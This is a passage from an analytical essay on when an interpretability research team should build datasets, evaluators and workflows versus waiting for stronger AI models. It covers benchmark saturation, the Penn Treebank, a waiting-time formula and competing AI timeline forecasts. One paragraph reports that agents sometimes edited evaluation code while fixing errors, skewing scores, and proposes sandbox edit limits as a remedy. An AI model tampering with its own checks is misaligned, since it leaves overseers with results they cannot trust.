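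Another remedy is to ask models about things that have not happened yet. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models papers published through 2025 and compared their research proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. Such a test needs no labeling, and new papers can replenish it every year. Like *TASTE*, however, it would give a low score to a proposal better than anything the field published.

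A test can also become too easy. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that test reasoning. R&D World reports that every frontier system scored below 1% at launch. *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model had reached 99.9% by September, using an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls.

Some tests are nearly saturated from the start. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of them for under $3 each.

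A saturated test can no longer rank the best models, but it can still show when a cheaper model or a new harness has broken something. Planted circuits would also remain useful for testing evaluators, even after every agent could find them. The team would need to keep writing subtler false explanations, but that is much less work than building a new benchmark.

### A question that stopped mattering

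The Penn Treebank remained useful for decades before it was overtaken in a different way. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began it in 1989, and Mitchell Marcus, Beatrice Santorini and Mary Ann Marcinkiewicz described it in 1993. Its best-known part contains about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, with every sentence divided into nested phrases. In "the cat sat on the mat", for instance, "the mat" is a noun phrase inside the phrase "on the mat". Developers wanted good parsers, the programs that recover this structure, because they expected translation and question-answering systems to need them.

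Researchers agreed on which articles to use for training and which for testing, so they could compare parsers built many years apart. Statistical parsers of the mid-1990s scored around 85% on the test articles. Later ones refined the treebank's grammatical categories automatically, and by 2018 neural networks scored about 95%. Each generation of parsers learned from the same trees as the one it replaced.

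Meanwhile, the systems that were expected to need parsers stopped using them. Neural translation systems, and later large language models, learned to handle sentences by training on ordinary text, without parse trees. Most developers no longer needed to know how a sentence parsed, even though the treebank's labels were as accurate as before and no better treebank had replaced it.

Parsing had been an intermediate step, so the treebank was valuable to these developers only while they believed the step was necessary. Its labels depended on a particular way of dividing the task into steps, as a fixed workflow does. The Protein Data Bank was less likely to lose its value because biologists wanted the protein structures themselves.

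Many of today's interpretability labels look more like parse trees than protein structures. A label that says which sparse-autoencoder feature represents Portuguese is useful as long as researchers explain networks through such features. They may stop doing so if Cammarata is right about studying neurons directly, or Steinhardt about training interpreters end to end. Labels for the roles of attention heads could become obsolete in the same way. A record of which change to a network stopped it from deceiving its users is less likely to lose its value, because people want that result for its own sake.

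Even obsolete labels can have new uses. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used the treebank's trees to study the language model BERT. They found that a simple transformation of its internal activity recovered much of a sentence's grammatical structure, although nobody had trained BERT on trees. Future researchers might similarly use old circuit labels to find out what an end-to-end interpreter has learned about a network without being told. But nobody designed the treebank for this, and the possibility of a similar use would be a poor reason to spend a year labelling circuits.

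### Waiting for AI to make the data

If later models can produce better data cheaply, the team might do best to wait. Machines have long helped with this kind of work. The treebank's annotators corrected an automatic parser's output instead of drawing every tree themselves.

How much AI can help depends on what makes an answer correct. In a network with a planted circuit, the answer follows from how someone built the network. An agent could build thousands of these networks, and people could use ablations to confirm that each one uses its circuit. Records of experiments on natural networks are similar, since a program can repeat any of the experiments. Data like this will probably become very easy to produce, which is a reason not to stockpile it now.

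Human judgements will stay time-consuming to collect. The schedule for *TASTE* implies about 90 hours of researchers' time for 92 usable pairs, or roughly an hour per pair. A model could produce such labels in seconds, but they would record the model's own preferences, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

Before people rely on data that an AI system has made, they need some reason to trust it, and the first reason can't come from the same system. A few dozen networks that people had built and checked themselves would let them test an agent's work before accepting thousands of networks from it. On this reasoning, the team should make a small set carefully, write a program that can generate more, and keep part of the set secret.

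Checking requires more than data. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that alignment progress depends mainly on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does. The paper criticises the assumption that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

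The time people spent on Bai and colleagues' evaluations makes this plausible. At 2.2 hours each, 1,000 pieces of agents' research would take one expert more than a working year to review. MechEvalAgent reduces the time per piece, but it missed 20 of the failures that people found, so someone still has to decide which of its verdicts to examine and what to do when a reviewer disagrees with it. Finding and training people who can make those decisions will take a laboratory much longer than buying more computing for its evaluator.

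## When preparation pays even if it will be replaced

People take years to learn to judge research, so a laboratory that will need such people should start training them early. Deciding whether to build a workflow is harder, because a stronger model may make it useless within months. Contrary to the bitter-lesson objection, this work is not always wasted, because a workflow can be used long enough to save at least as much effort as it took to build.

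### Counting the months in use

The value of a piece of preparation, measured in person-months of labour, is roughly

$$V = b\,m - c - r$$

where $b$ is the labour it saves each month, $m$ is the number of months people use it, $c$ is the cost of building it and $r$ is the cost of removing it later. Suppose a workflow saves one person-month every month, takes three to build and one to remove. It breaks even after four months. Over six months it gains two person-months, and over two months it loses two. Claude Code's developers had replaced all their code within six months, and on these figures a component that lasted that long would still have been worth writing.

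Build time also matters. One person would take three months to build this workflow, so it is worth building only if no model makes it obsolete within seven months of the start. If three people could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in one month, and the seven months would fall to five.

Removal is easy to forget when planning. The Anthropic engineer found that it can mean taking a harness apart piece by piece. A workflow has a lower $r$ if its parts can be switched off separately.

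Some preparation takes so little time that it is worth doing even if it is soon replaced. *Automating AI Safety*, a July 2025 post mainly about interpretability, suggests spending a day building a sandbox, a set of ready-made scripts that an agent can use to try variants of a sparse autoencoder. If this saved an hour per variant, it would make up for the day after about eight variants. The sandbox also limits which files the agent may edit. Agents had sometimes changed the evaluation code while fixing an error, which could make scores falsely high or low. A stronger model may not need the ready-made scripts, but the limit on editing would still be useful.

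The same post proposes that agents write their own guides to software libraries. Agents had kept misusing the NNsight library even when they had working examples. To write a guide, an agent attempts realistic tasks and records its mistakes and fixes. A fresh agent then tests the guide by working from it alone. The next model might not need the guide, but people would have put very little work into it.

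### When a later start finishes sooner

Even if preparation would be worth the effort, people might do better to start it later, with better tools. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this is true of computing in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubled every 18 months. For a long enough calculation, an astronomer could wait, buy a faster computer and still finish sooner than by starting immediately.

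Suppose that speed doubles every $T$ months and a job would take $W$ months at today's speed. Someone who waits $s$ months before starting will finish after

$$F(s) = s + W\,2^{-s/T}$$

months. Waiting longer increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where the derivative is zero:

$$1 - \frac{W\ln 2}{T}\,2^{-s/T} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W\,2^{-s/T} = \frac{T}{\ln 2}$$

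The left side of the second equation is how long the job would take at the speed available after the wait. The best time to start is therefore when that length has fallen to $T/\ln 2$, and a job already shorter than this should start at once. For a longer job, the best wait is

$$s^* = \frac{T}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{W\ln 2}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 18$, the threshold is 26 months. A 41-month calculation would finish about three months sooner if its owner waited a year before starting it.

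Nobody has measured $T$ for interpretability research. The nearest evidence is *TasteVal*, in which Jaffe and Sherburn compared how efficiently models and human experts choose experiments. A model is more efficient if it needs less experimental computing to match a given score. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring the computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

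Taking $T = 3$ for research speed is therefore an assumption, and probably a generous one. The *TasteVal* tasks fit on one GPU and give quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by at least half, though four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result. Interpretability researchers usually have no such scoring function.

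The table applies the formula to a 12-month job, using the *TasteVal* figures and the 1999 figure as possible values of $T$. All times are in months.

| Speed doubles every | Start at once if the job is under | Best wait for a 12-month job | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
| 14.6 | 21.1 | None | 12 |
| 18 | 26.0 | None | 12 |

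Waiting shortens a 12-month job only if speed doubles in less than 8.3 months. Only one of the two *TasteVal* trends is that fast.

### What the calculation leaves out

Gottbrath and colleagues assumed that a researcher buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. A team that pays for access to language models can usually switch to a better one partway through. If speed doubles every three months and the team always uses the latest model, it finishes the 12-month job in

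$$\frac{T}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{W\ln 2}{T}\right) \approx 5.7$$

months by starting immediately, which is three months sooner than by waiting. So the case for waiting is strongest for work tied to one model, such as training an activation oracle. It is weak for a pipeline that accepts any new model.

Starting immediately takes 5.7 months of work instead of 4.3, so waiting can still be sensible if people have something else worth doing.

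**Partial results** are a reason to start early, even if the team cannot switch models. With $T = 3$, a team that starts now will have done half the 12-month job after six months, while one that waits 4.4 months will have done 37%. The early team stays ahead until almost the end of the seventh month. Its lead matters if developers will begin training the next model after six months and could use whatever is ready, which is the situation Hobbhahn's head start is meant for.

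**Work that AI cannot speed up** should come first. Suppose such work, for example negotiating access to computing, takes four of the twelve months, and the rest can be done afterwards. Once those four months are over, the other eight months of work will take only 3.2 months, so the whole job takes 7.2 months with no time spent waiting.

**Integration delays** reduce the benefit of waiting. With $T = 3$, waiting saves about 3.3 months, but a team that then needed two months to learn to use an unfamiliar model in a real project would lose most of that saving.

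**Learning by doing** could matter more than any of these. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple models of how people and AI work together. The additive model sums their contributions, so human research becomes a small part of the total once AI does most of the work. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's research, and they get more out of the AI when they understand that research better. Under this model, experience gained today could be worth ten times as much later.

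The evidence so far supports each account in different circumstances. Chen and colleagues found that starting from human ideas made no difference when agents could score their own attempts, as the additive account predicts. The multiplicative account seems more plausible when people have to choose the question or decide whether to believe an answer. This gives the team a reason to study some circuits by hand, even if agents will soon do it faster, because the people who design its evaluator need to know how explanations go wrong.

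The trend may also end. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the waiting calculation for computer simulations, then warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. If AI stopped getting faster just as the team began its 4.4-month wait, the job would finish after 16.4 months, instead of the 12 it would have taken if the team had started immediately.

### Should researchers just wait for better models?

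*Automating AI Safety* argues that future automation does not make preparation pointless. AI already speeds up some safety research, and according to the post, full automation is unlikely to arrive suddenly, so techniques that help today may remain useful. The post also predicts integration delays.

The same post recommends delaying some large projects. It suggests that instead of spending seven months on a big project now, a researcher could often complete ten small projects in six months and then the big one in two more. The big project would finish a month later, but the researcher would also have ten other results.

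This example relies on a forecast that speed doubles about every 3.3 months, since the big project shrinks from seven months to two over half a year. If speed doubled every 14 months, the big project would still take 5.2 months after the wait and would finish more than four months later than if it had started immediately. Whether ten small projects are worth that delay depends on what they are. The post makes an exception for big projects that many later ones will need, such as ControlArena, a set of test environments from the UK's AI Security Institute.

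In the comments on *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, jacquesthibs argues that current models are already good enough to make progress and that the bottleneck is the infrastructure for using them. He thinks a concerted effort could make today's models as useful for safety research as the next generation, giving independent organisations an advantage over labs with better models. Another commenter doubts that outsiders should start with this work, because it needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and suggests joining a lab's safety team first.

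The harness experiments only partly support jacquesthibs, because the gain varied widely between tasks. A team that hopes its scaffolding will put it a whole model generation ahead should check early that the scaffolding helps at all.

In areas where Hobbhahn expects automation to have a strong effect, he suggests that researchers waiting for later AI systems could spend a good part of their time writing well-defined project proposals for those systems to carry out. This takes few resources and leaves nothing to remove later. It suits projects that many agents can run in parallel better than long sequences of work, because each step in a sequence depends on the result of the previous one.

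### Two forecasts from the same day

On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views of the next few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, this is when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

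The most important evidence Lifland and colleagues give is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple extrapolations of several trends then give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

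Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They would study bottlenecks and try to reduce them. In medicine, for example, they would ask how to make drug trials faster, since AI may find new drugs much sooner than anyone can test them.

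The two groups disagree more about what will follow from next year's test scores than about the scores themselves. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI could be planning interpretability research better than people before the team's year is over. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, agents may still need help with open-ended questions, and organisations will be slow to use the abilities agents do have. Interpretability includes both open-ended questions and tasks with easily checked answers.

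Forecasts of this kind can also change faster than a team can finish a project. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even their fastest forecast at the time gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's estimate three months later.

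When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling into one version of the AI Futures Project's model, that assumption alone moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes, among other things, that the ability to choose good problems will improve just as fast.

### Sorting the team's six candidates

The table lists the team's candidates roughly in order of expected life, shortest first. The effort, in person-months, and lead times are rough guesses for a small team.

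| Candidate | Expected life | Cost | Lead time | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook, prompts and critic | Until the next model or two | 1 | Weeks | Easy if parts switch off separately |
| Fixed routine | Until agents plan as well by themselves | 3 | 3 months | Harder if other code depends on it |
| Test networks with known circuits | While researchers study such circuits | 3 for a small set | 3 months | Nothing to remove |
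| Evaluator | While its definition of a good circuit stands | 6 | 4–6 months | New scores may not match old ones |
| Ablation function | While researchers use ablation | Under 1 | Days | Easy |
| Shared service | While somebody maintains it | 12 or more | 6 months or more | Hard once others rely on it |

The forecast affects the decision about the **fixed routine** most. Suppose the routine takes as much work and saves as much as in the earlier example. If agents plan equally well six months after the team starts, people will use the routine for only three months and lose one person-month overall. If it takes agents eighteen months, people will use the routine for fifteen and gain eleven person-months overall. Over fifteen months, the routine would need to save only 0.27 person-months a month to break even.

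A fixed routine for finding circuits has to save work to be worth building. Wen and colleagues' agents did better without a fixed sequence of steps. If the same is true of circuit-finding, the routine would not help, however long it lasted. The team can test this in a week by running its current agents with and without a rough version of the routine.

The plan for the **shared service** also depends partly on the forecast. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, agents will soon be able to write the software, but they will not be able to grant themselves computing power or permission to study private models. In that case, the team should negotiate agreements for both now and use existing software such as NNsight. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the team's own service could be in use for years, which makes its cost easier to justify.

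The forecast affects how many test networks to make now. People should build and check the first few dozen in either case. Under the faster forecast, later agents can write the program that generates thousands more, but under the slower one, the team should write it now.

The other three choices hardly change. The notebook's prompts and critic depend on the habits of one model, and both groups expect models to keep improving quickly, so the team should spend days on them, not months. The ablation function takes little work to write under any forecast, and an agent can do most of it.

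The evaluator is worth starting now whether or not AI researchers arrive in 2027. If they do, they will produce far more results than people can check by hand. If they do not, somebody will still have to catch the mistakes that today's agents make. The slowest part of building the evaluator is deciding which tests a circuit must pass, and faster programming does not speed that up much.

If developers agreed to the deliberate slowdown that Lifland and colleagues call for, the routine might remain useful for longer. The team can begin with the evaluator's tests and the hand-checked networks without predicting whether that will happen, and decide about the routine after seeing another model or two.
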